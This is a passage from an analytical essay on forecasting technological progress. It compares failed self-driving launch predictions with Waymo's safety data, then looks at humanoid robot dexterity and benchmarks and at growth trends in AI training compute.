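| Lyft, 2016 | Most of its rides in driverless cars by 2021 | Missed |
| Musk, 2016 | A hands-free drive from Los Angeles to New York by the end of 2017 | Missed |
| General Motors, 2017 | Driverless taxis in dense cities in 2019 | Missed |
| Musk, 2019 | A million robotaxis on the road in 2020 | Missed |

Rodney Brooks, a roboticist who co-founded the maker of the Roomba vacuum cleaner, keeps a longer list of twenty such forecasts by executives. His *Predictions Scorecard, 2026 January 01* (Brooks, 2026) reports that eighteen had fallen due by the end of 2025 and that none of those had come true. Like the schedule for Deep Thought's successor, most of the dates seem to have been set by people who had watched their own prototype improve, rather than by fitting a curve.

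Companies then began to leave the field. An Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018. Uber sold its self-driving unit in 2020, Lyft sold its own in 2021, and Ford and Volkswagen closed their joint venture, Argo AI, in 2022.

General Motors' subsidiary Cruise ran a public taxi service in San Francisco. In October 2023 a human driver hit a pedestrian there and threw her into the path of a Cruise car. The car hit her, stopped, and then tried to pull over to the kerb with her still underneath, dragging her about 20 feet. California suspended Cruise's permit, partly because the company had not been open about the dragging. General Motors stopped funding the service in December 2024.

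### Miles between failures

California gave the public something that looked like a trend. It required every company testing self-driving cars on its roads to report each year how often the technology had failed or the test driver had taken over for safety. These events are called disengagements. Google's project, which became a separate company called Waymo in 2016, reported the following:

| Report for | Miles tested in California | Disengagements | Miles per disengagement |
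|---|---|---|---|
| 2015 | 424,331 | 341 | 1,244 |
| 2016 | 635,868 | 124 | 5,128 |
| 2020 | 628,839 | 21 | 29,945 |
| 2021 | 2,325,843 | 292 | 7,965 |

A forecaster in early 2017 might have thought a car should fail no more than once in a million miles before it drove alone. Getting there from one failure per 5,000 miles takes a 200-fold improvement, or about 7.6 doublings. The distance between failures had just doubled twice in a year. At that pace, Waymo would have reached a million miles between failures in 2020, about when the carmakers meant to launch.

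Over the next four years the distance doubled only two and a half times. A forecaster who used that slower rate from the start would have predicted a million miles in 2028. Then in 2021 the distance fell by almost three quarters, though Waymo's cars are very unlikely to have become four times worse in a year. The company had opened a driverless taxi service near Phoenix the previous autumn.

Counting takeovers by test drivers was a poor way to measure what the cars could do. Companies had to judge for themselves which takeovers counted. They also chose the roads, so a company could improve its figure by testing on quiet ones and worsen it by trying something difficult. In the same car, a cautious test driver took over more often than a relaxed one. The count also treated harmless and dangerous takeovers alike. When Google replayed its early takeovers in simulation, it found only 13 in which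 the car would have hit something. The reports also left out Waymo's driverless trips in Arizona, which were the best evidence of what its cars could do.

### What a demonstration leaves out

Even an honest count of failures would have been hard to turn into a launch date. A car that fails once in 5,000 miles has a 98% chance of completing a 100-mile demonstration without a failure. For a car that fails once in a million miles, the chance is 99.99%, so a passenger could not tell the two apart. But in a taxi fleet that drives 4 million miles a week, about as many as Waymo's, cars of the first kind would fail 800 times a week and cars of the second kind four times.

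The later doublings also take more work than the early ones. If half of a car's failures come from ten common causes and the other half from ten thousand rare ones, all equally frequent, engineers can halve the failure rate by fixing the ten common causes. To halve it again, they must fix five thousand of the rare ones, and their test cars may go months without encountering any particular one. Real causes don't divide so neatly, but a team that starts with the most common problems will make fast progress at first and should expect it to slow.

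Cruise's accident shows how odd rare cases can be. Pulling over is usually right after a minor collision, but in this case it was terrible. Brooks describes a milder case from November 2025, when he was receiving a heavy pallet on a steep street in San Francisco and the load stuck out beyond the side of the lorry. An empty Waymo tried three times to squeeze past, and each time Brooks walked towards it to make it back away. He thought any human driver would have understood the scene and turned round.

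Some rare events also affect the whole fleet at once, which a failure rate per mile does not capture. During a power cut in San Francisco on 20 December 2025, Waymo's cars crossed more than 7,000 dark traffic lights. Waymo had programmed the cars to treat dark lights as four-way stops, but they sometimes sent a remote worker a request for confirmation. The cars sent so many requests at once that replies were delayed, and waiting cars blocked junctions until Waymo paused the service.

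Two researchers at the RAND Corporation, a policy institute, had already worked out how much driving it would take to prove a car safe. In 2016 Kalra and Paddock, in *Driving to Safety*, took as their standard the American death rate of 1.09 per 100 million miles. If a car has a chance F of a fatal failure in each mile, its chance of driving n miles without one is (1 − F)ⁿ. To be 95% confident that the true rate is no worse than F, a tester needs so many clean miles that a car with rate F would have managed them only 5% of the time:

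n = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − F)

Because human driving causes 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, self-driving cars would have to travel 275 million miles without a death to show that they are at least as safe. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would take twelve and a half years to cover that distance, and Google's cars had driven 1.3 million miles since 2009. Showing that a car was 20% safer than people would take about 11 billion miles, because the tester has to distinguish two similar rates of a very rare event. Injuries are more common, so the same test for injuries would take 3.9 million miles without one.

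Kalra and Paddock concluded that nobody could prove a car safe by test-driving it before selling it, and they recommended simulation, pilot schemes and rules that regulators could adjust as evidence came in. Their figures also imply that a company that met its 2020 launch date could not have known from its own mileage whether its cars killed fewer people than human drivers did.

### Waymo's expansion

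Waymo opened its San Francisco service to everyone in June 2024. Its weekly rides rose from 10,000 in May 2023 to 250,000 in April 2025, doubling about every five months. eWeek's *Waymo's Safety Stats Are So Good* extended that growth to a million rides a week by early 2026. In February 2026 Waymo reported a little over 400,000.

Growth has slowed further in California, where Waymo has driven more than half of its miles. *Waymo's California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* (Hubbard, 2026) reports, from the state regulator's data, that the company gave about 357,000 rides a week there in September 2026, 50% more than a year earlier but only 8% more than at the spring peak. In the third quarter, its cars there drove 48% of their miles without a passenger.

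Waymo's service area has grown faster than its number of rides. The company served five American cities at the end of 2025 and 15 by August 2026, according to *Waymo is growing faster than ever. So are its glitches* (The Star, 2026), though other counts that autumn were as low as 13. In September it opened its service to the public in Denver, San Diego and Tampa (Compton, *Waymo expands driverless robotaxi service to 3 major US cities*, 2026). In late October it added nearly 250 square miles across five markets (Lambert, *Waymo adds nearly 250 square miles of robotaxi coverage in 5 cities*, 2026).

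By the end of June 2026, Waymo's cars had driven 271.3 million miles with nobody at the wheel, almost exactly the distance that Kalra and Paddock had wanted driven without a death. But in January 2025 a speeding car ran into a line of stopped vehicles in San Francisco, including an empty Waymo, and killed a person. Nobody blames the Waymo for that death, but a count that ignores fault includes it. A few deaths more or fewer would change the result, so the mileage still can't settle whether Waymo's cars kill fewer people per mile than human drivers do.

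Waymo publishes a comparison with human drivers in five of its cities, counting crashes regardless of who caused them. Its cars had about 180 crashes that injured somebody, 82% fewer than the roughly 1,020 expected if humans had driven the same distance. They had about three crashes with a serious injury or a death, 95% fewer than the 58 expected with human drivers. Injuries to pedestrians were 93% lower than with human drivers.

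Waymo did this analysis itself. It raised the human injury figure on the assumption that 32% of crashes are not reported to the police, but without that correction its cars would still have had about 74% fewer injury crashes than human drivers. It also adjusted the comparison for the parts of each city where its cars drive most. Quartz (2026) reports analysts' complaint that the cars keep to urban roads that Waymo has mapped in advance. The result therefore applies only to such roads, where the gap is too large for either adjustment to explain.

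The human benchmark leaves out freeways. Planetizen's *Waymos are off of highways — again. But why?* (2026) notes that Waymo keeps having trouble on them. The industry had expected freeways to be easy, since they have no pedestrians and no left turns across traffic. Waymo took its cars off freeways in May 2026 after several safety incidents and began to return at the end of July.

On 11 November California's Department of Motor Vehicles restricted Waymo's use of freeways, calling it "an imminent hazard to public safety". Waymos had repeatedly driven into active roadworks, according to Potter in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*. One had also tried to overtake a Highway Patrol vehicle that was deliberately slowing traffic, Campbell (2026) reports in *Waymo is pausing all freeway rides*. Within a week Waymo had stopped freeway trips nationwide. It had offered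 them in five of its 13 operating areas, according to Aguilar Prieto (2026) in *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars*.

### Tesla's different bet

Tesla sells its customers Full Self-Driving, a system that steers the car while the owner watches and remains legally responsible. Tesla trains the software on data from those cars and uses only cameras, while Waymo also uses radar and lidar, which measures distance with laser pulses. A serious argument for Tesla's approach is that cameras are cheap, customers pay for the fleet that gathers the data, and software that worked without a driver could spread much faster than Waymo can build and equip taxis.

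So far Tesla has been slow to run its taxis without human supervision. Its taxi service began in Austin in June 2025 with about 30 cars and an employee in the front passenger seat. Tesla had reported at least seven accidents by October. Musk promised 500 cars in the city by the end of the year, then reduced the target to doubling the fleet. Brooks wrote in *House Cleaning My January 1, 2018 Predictions*, in the summer of 2026, that every Tesla taxi still had a human driver in it or in a car following behind. Brooks is no admirer of Musk, and Tesla has kept expanding since. By late October its service area in Houston alone covered about 250 square miles.

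Waymo argues that improving a driver-assistance system until it can drive alone is a "false summit", because supervised miles cannot teach a system what it learns when nobody is there to intervene (Lambert 2026, *Waymo takes a shot at Tesla's self-driving*). Waymo competes with Tesla and has an interest in saying this, but the point about evidence is sound whichever sensors turn out to be best. When an attentive owner catches a car's mistakes, the mileage does not show how often the car would have crashed by itself. Tesla may still be right about cameras, but the dates it predicted for self-driving have been wrong for a decade.

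### How the sceptic did

On 1 January 2018, when enthusiasm was near its height, Brooks published a list of dated predictions and promised to score them every year until 2050. In most of them, he predicted that something would happen no earlier than a given year. The table covers his predictions about driverless cars, but not those about flying or electric cars. The verdicts in the last column sometimes differ from his.

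| Forecast | No earlier than | What happened | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Freeway lane reserved for driverless cars | 2021 | None | Held |
| Driverless taxis in one major city, with fixed stops and limits on weather and hours | 2021 | Waymo opened in Phoenix's suburbs in October 2020 | Disputable |
| Driverless delivery vehicles in a small part of a major city | 2023 | Nuro began pizza deliveries in one Houston neighbourhood in 2021 | Disputable |
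| Profitable garage where cars park themselves | 2023 | None | Held |
| Lane where driverless cars communicate and drive close together | 2024 | None | Held |
| Driverless taxis in ten major cities | 2025 | Waymo was in three when 2025 began | Held |
| City centre closed to human drivers | 2027 | None | Almost certain to hold |
| Driverless taxis in 50 of the 100 biggest cities | 2028 | About 15 by late 2026 | Likely to hold |
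| Driverless taxis that pick up and drop off anywhere in part of a major city | 2032 | Waymo offered something very close in San Francisco in 2024 | Eight years too pessimistic |

Of Brooks's six forecasts whose dates have passed, four clearly held and two depend on definitions. That is far better than the executives' record of none out of eighteen. But a forecast that something won't happen before 2021 is also correct if it never happens, so a pessimist can easily be right. Brooks took a bigger risk in predicting that some city would close its centre to human drivers *by* 2031. He was too optimistic about this, and now thinks the prediction is in grave danger of failing.

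Brooks's forecast for 2032 matters most, because it describes the service that the companies had been promising. General Motors had forecast it for 2019 and Brooks for 2032 at the earliest, and Waymo was providing it in 2024. Brooks, the sceptic, was therefore further off than General Motors, although Waymo was the company that delivered what General Motors had promised.

Brooks files this under "hemming and hawing", a category he added for achievements that look like what he predicted but differ underneath, rather than counting it as a plain miss. Waymo's cars call on remote workers when they are stuck, and he had meant cars that didn't need such help. He has a point, since remote staff cost money and there weren't enough of them during the December power cut. But his January scorecard repeats a belief that the cars need help every few miles. The California data that Hubbard analysed show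 4.9 stops for remote assistance per 1,000 miles, or about one every 200 miles. The data may leave out advice given to moving cars, but a passenger could take dozens of trips without one of these stops. By the standards of 2018, a car that arrives empty, drives a passenger across San Francisco and leaves again should count as self-driving.

### A failed trend or a misjudged level

This history can be read as a failure of the trend, since most of the companies gave up, the distance between disengagements stopped doubling every six months, and nobody can buy a car that drives itself everywhere. It can also be read as showing that the cars kept getting better, but people had misjudged how good the cars needed to be.

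Waymo's injury record is strong evidence against a ceiling on the technology. Its cars surpassed the human level on city streets, but took much longer to do so than the demonstrations had suggested. Developers who left the business mostly ran out of money or patience before anyone could tell whether their systems would have reached that level. The second reading is therefore nearer the truth, but it understates the forecasters' error. The imaginary forecaster of 2017 chose a demanding level, a million miles, and still predicted 2020 by wrongly assuming that the pace of one good year would last. This error in the doubling time mattered more than the choice of level.

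There was also never a single level of reliability for the cars to reach. Each new kind of road or weather brings situations that the cars have not met, so a failure rate from downtown Phoenix does not apply to a freeway with roadworks. The public may also judge the cars by something other than their average safety. California's regulator took Waymo off the state's freeways because of a handful of mistakes that a human driver would have found easy to avoid, although the company's latest figures showed 82% fewer injury crashes than human drivers on city streets.

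## Humanoid and general-purpose robots

Unlike a self-driving car, a robot that loads a dishwasher or fits a car part has to touch objects to do its job, which engineers have found harder to achieve and measure. No regulator required robot makers to report their failures every year, as California did for self-driving cars, so forecasters have relied mostly on demonstrations. Their optimism has surged several times since 2012.

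### Moravec's paradox

Moravec, who predicted lizard-like robots by 2010, had himself described the main obstacle in *Mind Children*. He observed that computers could fairly easily match adults at checkers or intelligence tests, but that giving them a one-year-old's perception and mobility was difficult or impossible. He attributed the difference to evolution, which has refined sight and movement for hundreds of millions of years but abstract reasoning for perhaps a hundred thousand. The brain performs the older skills unconsciously, so they feel effortless and people underestimate how much computation they take.

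Picking up a cup is hard for a robot partly because of the physics of contact. Smooth equations describe an arm moving through empty air, but when a fingertip meets the cup, the force on it jumps within milliseconds and then depends on friction and on fractions of a millimetre in position. Simulators only approximate these effects, so skills learned in simulation often fail on a real robot.

People handle objects largely by touch. A human hand has about 17,000 touch receptors, while most robot hands have few sensors or none. Brooks, in *Why Today's Humanoids Won't Learn Dexterity*, adds that robot hands have barely changed. The parallel-jaw gripper, two fingers that move together and apart, dates from the mid-1960s and is still the dominant robot hand. Nobody has made jointed fingers that are strong and durable enough for industrial work.

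Training data are also scarce. Language models learn from text that people had already written for other purposes, but nobody had recorded the forces and finger movements of everyday work. Developers often create such data by teleoperation, in which a person steers the robot through a task while it records. One full-time operator produces less than 2,000 hours of data a year.

Physical practice is also slow. A chess program can play thousands of games overnight, but a robot works in real time, wears out, and needs somebody to put the objects back. Checking the result takes a long time too. By the formula Kalra and Paddock applied to cars, a robot would need about 3,000 attempts without a failure to show that it fails less than once in a thousand. At two minutes an attempt, testing a single task would take 100 hours.

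### Three earlier surges

After the Fukushima nuclear accident of 2011, DARPA set up the DARPA Robotics Challenge, a contest for robots that could work in a disaster area. In the finals in June 2015, each of the 23 teams had an hour to get a robot to drive a car, get out, open a door, turn a valve, cut through a wall, complete a surprise task, cross rubble and climb stairs. People controlled the robots remotely over a connection that DARPA deliberately degraded. Three teams completed all eight tasks, the fastest in just under 45 minutes. Many of the other robots fell over, and videos of the falls became the contest's best-known result.

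Optimists could still point to a steep improvement. At the trials eighteen months earlier, teams had half an hour for each task. Gill Pratt, who ran the contest, published an article that summer asking whether robotics was about to have a "Cambrian explosion", a reference to the period when animal life diversified rapidly. Pratt cited exponential growth in computing, data storage and communications, and expected robots to benefit from deep learning and from sharing what they learned.

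Those technologies kept improving, but no wave of disaster robots followed. The argument failed at its last step, because a robot that could finish a known course with human operators could not necessarily do useful work in an unfamiliar building. Google, which had bought several robotics companies in 2013, sold the best known, Boston Dynamics, in 2017. Pratt had named no date, and he was right that deep learning would matter, so his article holds up better as an account of causes than as a forecast.

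Rethink Robotics, which Brooks founded in 2008, tried to put cheap general-purpose robots into small factories. Its two-armed Baxter, launched in 2012 at about $22,000, was safe to stand next to, and a worker could teach it a task by moving its arms. The company expected cameras and software, which were getting cheaper, to make up for the limitations of inexpensive mechanical parts. By Brooks's account, it sold thousands of Baxters and of a later one-armed model, Sawyer. But Baxter was too imprecise for many factory jobs, and more accurate arms from the Danish company Universal Robots outsold it many times over. Rethink closed in October 2018 after raising nearly $150 million. It had achieved the price and ease of use it wanted but misjudged the performance customers needed.

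In October 2019 OpenAI showed a five-fingered robot hand solving a Rubik's cube. A standard algorithm worked out which faces to turn, and a neural network moved the fingers. The network was trained only in simulation, where OpenAI kept varying the cube's size, the friction and other conditions so that its skills would carry over to the real world. The hand succeeded in two of ten attempts with the hardest scrambles, which take 26 turns to undo, and in six of ten with scrambles that take 15 turns.

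A year earlier, OpenAI had used about 100 years of simulated practice to teach the hand to turn a block. The cube took about 13,000 years, or seven more doublings. If simulated practice improved dexterity, more computing power would improve it further. But the hand had learned to handle a cube, and OpenAI had no similar supply of practice for other manual work. By July 2021 it had disbanded the team. Wojciech Zaremba, the co-founder who had led it, said that progress was faster in fields with plentiful data. OpenAI could still have bought more computation, but continuing the trend would also have required more varied data, which nobody was supplying.

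### From camera images to movements

The present surge began when developers found a way to reuse what language models learn from the web. A vision-language-action model takes camera images and a written instruction and produces movements. RT-2, which Google DeepMind introduced in 2023, works roughly like this:

1. A network that has already learned from images and text on the web receives the current camera image and an instruction such as "pick up the apple".
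2. It outputs a short string of numbers, in the same way that it would output words. They specify how far to move and rotate the gripper in each direction and how far to open it, with 256 possible values for each.
3. The robot makes that small movement, the camera takes a new image, and the cycle repeats between one and five times a second.

Developers train the model on recordings of teleoperated robots, adjusting the network until it predicts the operator's next movement. The web data help the model handle things that the recordings lack. RT-2 succeeded in 62% of tests with unfamiliar objects, settings or instructions, against 32% for its predecessor, which was not trained on web data. Newer models produce smoother movements. π0, which the company Physical Intelligence released in 2024, generates 50 movements at a time.

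Some models also plan in words before they move. Google DeepMind (2025) describes how its Gemini Robotics 1.5 sorts laundry by colour. The model works out that white clothes belong in one bin and coloured ones in another, then plans each step, such as picking up a red sweater. Slashdot's *Google's Gemini Can Now Stomp Around as a Humanoid Robot* reports that DeepMind trained the successor, Gemini Robotics 2, with teleoperation, video and simulation, and that no model can yet do a wide range of complex tasks without specific training.

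In 2024 Fanqi Lin, Yingdong Hu and colleagues at Tsinghua University measured how robots' success grows with training data, using over 40,000 demonstrations and more than 15,000 tests on real robots. Performance in new places with new objects improved roughly as a power law of the number of places and objects in the training data, so each doubling of variety cut the remaining shortfall by a similar fraction. Extra demonstrations in the same place soon stopped helping. For two tasks, pouring water and positioning a computer mouse, four people could collect enough data in an afternoon to reach about 90% success.

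Thompson measured this kind of link between input and ability for chess, and it makes the present surge better founded than the earlier ones. But each curve covers one simple task. In 2025 the company Generalist AI reported a power law across 270,000 hours of varied manipulation, but it was for the model's error in predicting movements. Nobody has established how that error relates to success at completing tasks.

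### What robots could do in 2026

*Where Autonomy Works* (Rivière and Denain, February 2026) assessed robots task by task for Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress. It found autonomous machines already delivering food and, with over 99% reliability, picking warehouse goods. Most other handling tasks remained in the laboratory, where robots typically took three to ten times as long as a person. The main obstacle was transferring skills to new tasks and places, as most demonstrations showed a robot doing what it had practised, where it had practised it. Laundry folding and tidying were exceptions, which Physical Intelligence's models had managed in unfamiliar homes.

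*Gemini Robotics 2.5* (Parada, 2026) introduced DeepMind's next vision-language-action model in November 2026. DeepMind tested it on Mercedes-Benz production lines in Hungary and Germany with Apollo 2, a humanoid made by Apptronik. According to Gasgoo's *Google Upgrades Robot “Brain,” Mercedes-Benz Plant Tests Achieve 96% Success Rate* (2026), Gemini Robotics 2.5 moved the robot's arms and hands to pick up loose metal brackets and place them in the right containers, while another model tracked the workflow. The robot succeeded 96% of the time in what the companies call a proof of concept.

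One failure in 25 would be impressive in a laboratory but troublesome on a production line. *DeepMind发布Gemini Robotics 2.5* (2026), from the Chinese news site 凤凰网, points out that DeepMind did not disclose the number of attempts, how long they took or the speed of the line. The number of attempts matters a great deal because 24 successes in 25 could plausibly reflect a true success rate anywhere from 80% to nearly 100%, while 960 in 1,000 would narrow the range to about 95–97%.

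DeepMind's figures for other tasks vary widely. Humanoid Guide's *Google DeepMind demonstrates Gemini Robotics 2 humanoid control* gives the earlier model's July results. The figures for version 2.5 come from another Chinese report, 智东西's *谷歌端出最强机器人VLA！奔驰车间实测，干活成功率96%* (2026).

| Task | Model | Success |
|---|---|---|
| Unscrew a light bulb | Gemini Robotics 2 | 92% |
| Screw in a light bulb | Gemini Robotics 2 | 36% |
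| Tie a rubbish bag | Gemini Robotics 2 | 44% |
| Pick something up from a table | Gemini Robotics 2 | 68% |
| Pick something up from the floor | Gemini Robotics 2 | 46% |
| Close a toolbox lid | Gemini Robotics 2.5 | 93%, up from 0% |
| Take down a hanging mug and set it on a table | Gemini Robotics 2.5 | 75%, up from 29% |
| Sweep rubbish into a dustpan | Gemini Robotics 2.5 | 52%, up from 0% |

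Screwing in a bulb is much harder than taking one out, because the robot has to line up the threads before it turns the bulb. The jump from 0% to 93% on the toolbox also shows that a low score may be of little use in predicting later performance, since a forecaster who saw only the 0% could not have known whether the model was close to succeeding.

General-purpose language models can now also control robots, usually by writing code. Artificial Analysis' *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (2026) tested them on a simulated Unitree G1, a humanoid with 29 joints, three-fingered hands and a camera in its head. Each model had five practice episodes per task and could keep only the notes and code it wrote. It then attempted the task in ten new scenes with different rooms, lighting and details. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in 61 of its 100 episodes across ten tasks, ahead of Anthropic's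 Claude Fable 5.2 with 43.

The best model always succeeded at playing a melody on a toy piano, adding a number on an abacus and fitting a part from a conveyor onto a cart. But in 90 attempts by all the models, only five dishes ended up in the dishwasher rack, and no attempt finished with any laundry in the washing machine. This is close to what Moravec described, though the conveyor task also takes some manual precision. Handling soft laundry and loading a crowded rack take more, and success in simulation may not carry over to a real kitchen.

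Another simulated contest produced a similar split in October. The technology outlet 新智元's *全球顶级角斗场RoboColiseum爆冷！Opus 5.5竟击败GPT6、Gemini 4* reports that four leading language models beat specialised robot models at following instructions and understanding space, but all four lost to the best specialised model at tasks such as opening doors and pouring. One language model recognised a cooking pot but gripped it awkwardly. It lifted the pot without trouble once the testers told it to use the handles.

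How a language model connects to the robot also affects these scores. In tests by Anthropic, models mostly failed when they had to control the joints directly and did much better when they supervised a controller already trained to move the robot. The models are also slow. The essay *Robot-Use Agents* attributes this to the time they spend thinking between commands and to internet delays, and predicts that developers will overcome both.

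### Production targets and deliveries

Several companies have planned production as though the remaining problems were nearly solved. In January 2025 Musk said Tesla intended to build about 10,000 of its Optimus humanoids that year but would probably build several thousand. In March his target was 5,000 for the year and about 50,000 for 2026. The market research firm Omdia estimated that manufacturers shipped about 13,000 humanoids worldwide in 2025, very few of them Tesla's.

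| Maker | Plan | Shipped in 2025, by Omdia's estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Tesla | 5,000 to 10,000 in 2025 | About 150 |
| Agility Robotics | A factory able to build 10,000 a year | About 150 |
| AgiBot | Up to 5,000 in 2025 | About 5,100 |

AgiBot, a Chinese company, met its target, so at least one company can build humanoids in quantity. But shipped robots are not necessarily doing jobs. Many of the Chinese machines went to laboratories, universities, showrooms and centres that collect training data. In January 2026 Musk told investors that Optimus was still in research and development and was not doing material work in Tesla's factories.

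The humanoids now at work do narrow jobs. Figure, an American maker, reported that its robots loaded more than 90,000 sheet-metal parts in 1,250 hours at a BMW plant in South Carolina, or about 72 parts an hour. Agility's robots moved 100,000 plastic boxes in a warehouse in Georgia. These are real jobs, but they involve repeating a few motions in a fixed place, and Rivière and Denain conclude that a humanoid is rarely the best design for industrial work. A wheeled machine or a fixed arm can usually do it more simply. Investors hope that one humanoid will do thousands of jobs, but counts of robots shipped or boxes moved don't measure progress toward that goal.

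### Learning dexterity from video

The hope for general-purpose humanoids depends on their hands, and in September 2025 Brooks argued that the leading companies were training those hands on the wrong data. Figure planned to teach its humanoids from first-person video of people doing everyday tasks, reasoning that a humanoid sees and moves much as a person does. Tesla had workers wear helmets and backpacks fitted with five cameras while they folded shirts and picked up objects.

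Video shows where fingers go, but not how hard they press or what they feel. Developers often point out that neural networks learned speech, images and language from raw data once engineers stopped hand-coding rules. Brooks replied that engineers had first prepared the right data. Speech recognition, for example, used decades of telephone research into which parts of a sound a listener needs. Nobody has a comparable tradition of recording touch. Brooks called it "pure fantasy thinking" to expect humanoids to replace people at manual work within decades.

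Scientific American contrasts Brooks's forecast with that of Jensen Huang, head of the chipmaker Nvidia. Brooks predicted that the first profitable deployment of humanoids with even minimal dexterity was more than ten years away, while Huang had called the gap a "few-years-away problem" in March 2025. Nvidia sells chips to robot makers, and Brooks runs a company that makes wheeled warehouse robots, so both have a commercial interest in the answer.

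The best reply to Brooks comes from Benjie Holson, a colleague he had cited. Holson had listed the weaknesses of robots trained by demonstration, including their lack of touch and force sensing, and had proposed a "robot Olympics" of household tasks to expose them. Physical Intelligence's robots then completed several of the tasks, including using a key and spreading peanut butter, with cameras alone. In Scientific American's *He built the ultimate test for humanoid robots, and they beat it*, Holson admits he "wildly underestimated" what vision and simple grippers could do. He had expected using the key to require force sensing, but more demonstrations were enough.

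This is strong evidence against the claim that such tasks need a sense of touch, but weaker evidence that robots can learn them from videos of people. The robots learned from recordings of operators steering them through each task hundreds of times, so the data included the robots' own movements. Rivière and Denain add that the robots succeeded in only about 52% of attempts on average, and that the one using a key was five times slower than a person and was never tested on an unfamiliar lock. Amazon's Vulcan, one of the few dexterous robots in regular warehouse use, does have force sensors.

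Brooks may be right about touch but wrong about the date of the first profitable deployment. The Chinese battery maker CATL uses humanoids to plug connectors on flexible cables into battery packs, and claims 99% reliability at human speed. If those robots earn back their cost, the first profitable deployment has already happened. His broader prediction, that humanoids will not soon match human hands across ordinary work, seems much more likely to hold.

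### A measure for robots

Robotics has one long-running, reliable statistic, the number of industrial robots that factories install each year. It has roughly doubled in a decade, but most of those robots repeat fixed movements, so the count measures investment more than ability. Prices are also a poor measure of ability. Unitree offered its G1 humanoid for $16,000 in 2024 and a smaller model for $5,900 in 2025, but neither could do the housework.

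The nearest thing to a general measure of robot ability covers only two years. Playground's *The Robot Frontier Is Accelerating* (2026) combines results from many robot benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule, into one rating. As in chess, the gap between two ratings gives the odds that one model will outscore the other on the same benchmark. The top-rated model's odds of outscoring π0 doubled about every five months from October 2024, then about every five weeks from September 2026. By November 2026 they were about 100 to one.

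Playground extrapolates both rates. On a demanding test with real robots, the best language model now completes one in ten of the hardest tasks, taking about 30 minutes and $115 for each success. If the faster pace lasts another year, the best model would complete nine in ten, taking about three minutes and $12 for each success. At the slower pace, it would complete about a quarter. The odds of success would have to rise 81-fold for the first forecast and threefold for the second.

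The faster rate depends largely on two models, released eight days apart, that account for almost three quarters of the doublings in those three months. Specialised robot models stayed on the slower trend. Playground, which offers to evaluate developers' models, thinks the leading laboratories have begun to train their models for robot control, but its data cannot confirm this. If they have, the ratings may keep rising at the new pace, or they may have jumped once as the laboratories caught up on neglected work, and three months of results are too few to show which.

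Berliner could also compare a program's chess rating with the world champion's. Playground's odds compare robots with another robot, π0, so a hundredfold lead does not show how close the leading robot is to human performance. The index can support a short-term forecast of which tasks robots will complete on these benchmarks, but it does not show when a general-purpose household robot will arrive.

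Forecasting progress on a single job takes less data. To raise the Mercedes robot's success rate from 96% to the 99.9% that the best warehouse systems may achieve, DeepMind would have to cut the robot's failure rate fortyfold, which means halving it a little more than five times. A second result from the same production line would give a first estimate of how long each halving takes.

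## Training compute and scaling laws

Unlike robot makers, developers of language models have a formula connecting a measure of a model's performance to an input they can buy. That input is training compute, the number of calculations used to train the model. Moravec based his forecasts on the falling price of calculations, but training compute has grown much faster than prices have fallen. According to Epoch AI's *Data on AI Models*, most of that growth has come from higher spending.

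### How fast training compute has grown

OpenAI's *AI and compute* (2018) popularized the trend in training compute. It estimated the compute used to train 15 well-known systems, either by counting operations or by multiplying hardware speed by training time. Between AlexNet, an image-recognition network of 2012, and AlphaGo Zero, DeepMind's Go program of 2017, training compute grew 300,000-fold. It doubled every 3.4 months, whereas at the pace of Moore's law it would have grown only sevenfold in total.

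Later counts covered more systems and showed slower growth. *Compute Trends Across Three Eras of Machine Learning* (Sevilla, Heim and colleagues, 2022) covered about 120 systems going back to 1952. Epoch AI extended the count in *Training compute of frontier AI models* (2024) and again in *Trends in AI* (updated November 2026).

| Count | Systems | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2018 | 15 well-known systems, 2012–2018 | 3.4 months |
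| Sevilla and colleagues, 2022 | 98 milestone systems, 2010–2022 | 5.6 months |
| Sevilla and colleagues, 2022 | 16 unusually large systems, 2015–2022 | 9.9 months |
| Epoch AI, 2024 | The ten largest at any time, since 2018 | 5.8 months |
| Epoch AI, 2026 | Leading language models, since 2020 | 5.2 months |

Over eight years, a quantity that doubles every six months grows 65,536-fold, while one that doubles every 3.4 months grows about 300-million-fold.

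Much of the gap comes from the first and last systems on OpenAI's trend line, AlexNet and AlphaGo Zero. AlexNet trained on two graphics cards, so for a few years researchers could multiply their compute by using more of the cards already on sale. AlphaGo Zero was an outlier because most of its training compute went into simulating games. Epoch AI found that AlphaGo Zero and a sister program alone make compute growth for the largest systems look faster before them and slower afterwards.

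A forecaster who started from AlphaGo Zero would have made the opposite mistake and predicted too little growth. *“AI and Compute” trend isn't predictive of what is happening* (Lyzhov, 2021) correctly pointed out that the compute used in the largest training run had doubled less than once in three years, after about ten doublings in the three years before. The pause was temporary, because language models had started with little compute and were still catching up with AlphaGo Zero. GPT-3 caught up in 2020, after which the record began to rise again, and GPT-4 used nearly 70 times as much compute as GPT-3.

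In 2024 Epoch AI recommended assuming, as a baseline, that training compute would grow four to five times a year in the near future. Google's Gemini Ultra, announced in December 2023, took about 5 × 10^25 operations to train, so the baseline implied a training run of 4.5 to 6.4 × 10^26 operations by July 2025. That month xAI released Grok 4, which Epoch AI estimates took about 5 × 10^26. The forecast was good, though the compute figures for both models are estimates by outsiders. OpenAI kept GPT-4's training compute secret, and its main rivals have mostly done the same.

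### Warnings about cost

OpenAI's Greg Brockman told a committee of the US House of Representatives in 2018 that he expected training compute to keep doubling every 3.4 months for five more years. That would have multiplied it by about 200,000. The largest known run five years later, GPT-4, used about 125 times as much compute as AlphaGo Zero.

Carey (2018) recorded Brockman's remark in a footnote to *Interpreting AI compute trends* and thought it bold. Carey put the cost of AlphaGo Zero at about $10 million. The compute used in the largest training runs was growing tenfold a year, but the price of compute took four to twelve years to fall tenfold, so the cost of the largest run would rise tenfold every 1.1 to 1.4 years. Within about four years it would reach $20 billion, roughly the annual research and development budget of Amazon or Google at the time. A government willing to spend 1% of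 American GDP could sustain the trend for five or six years, and much cheaper hardware might extend that to ten.

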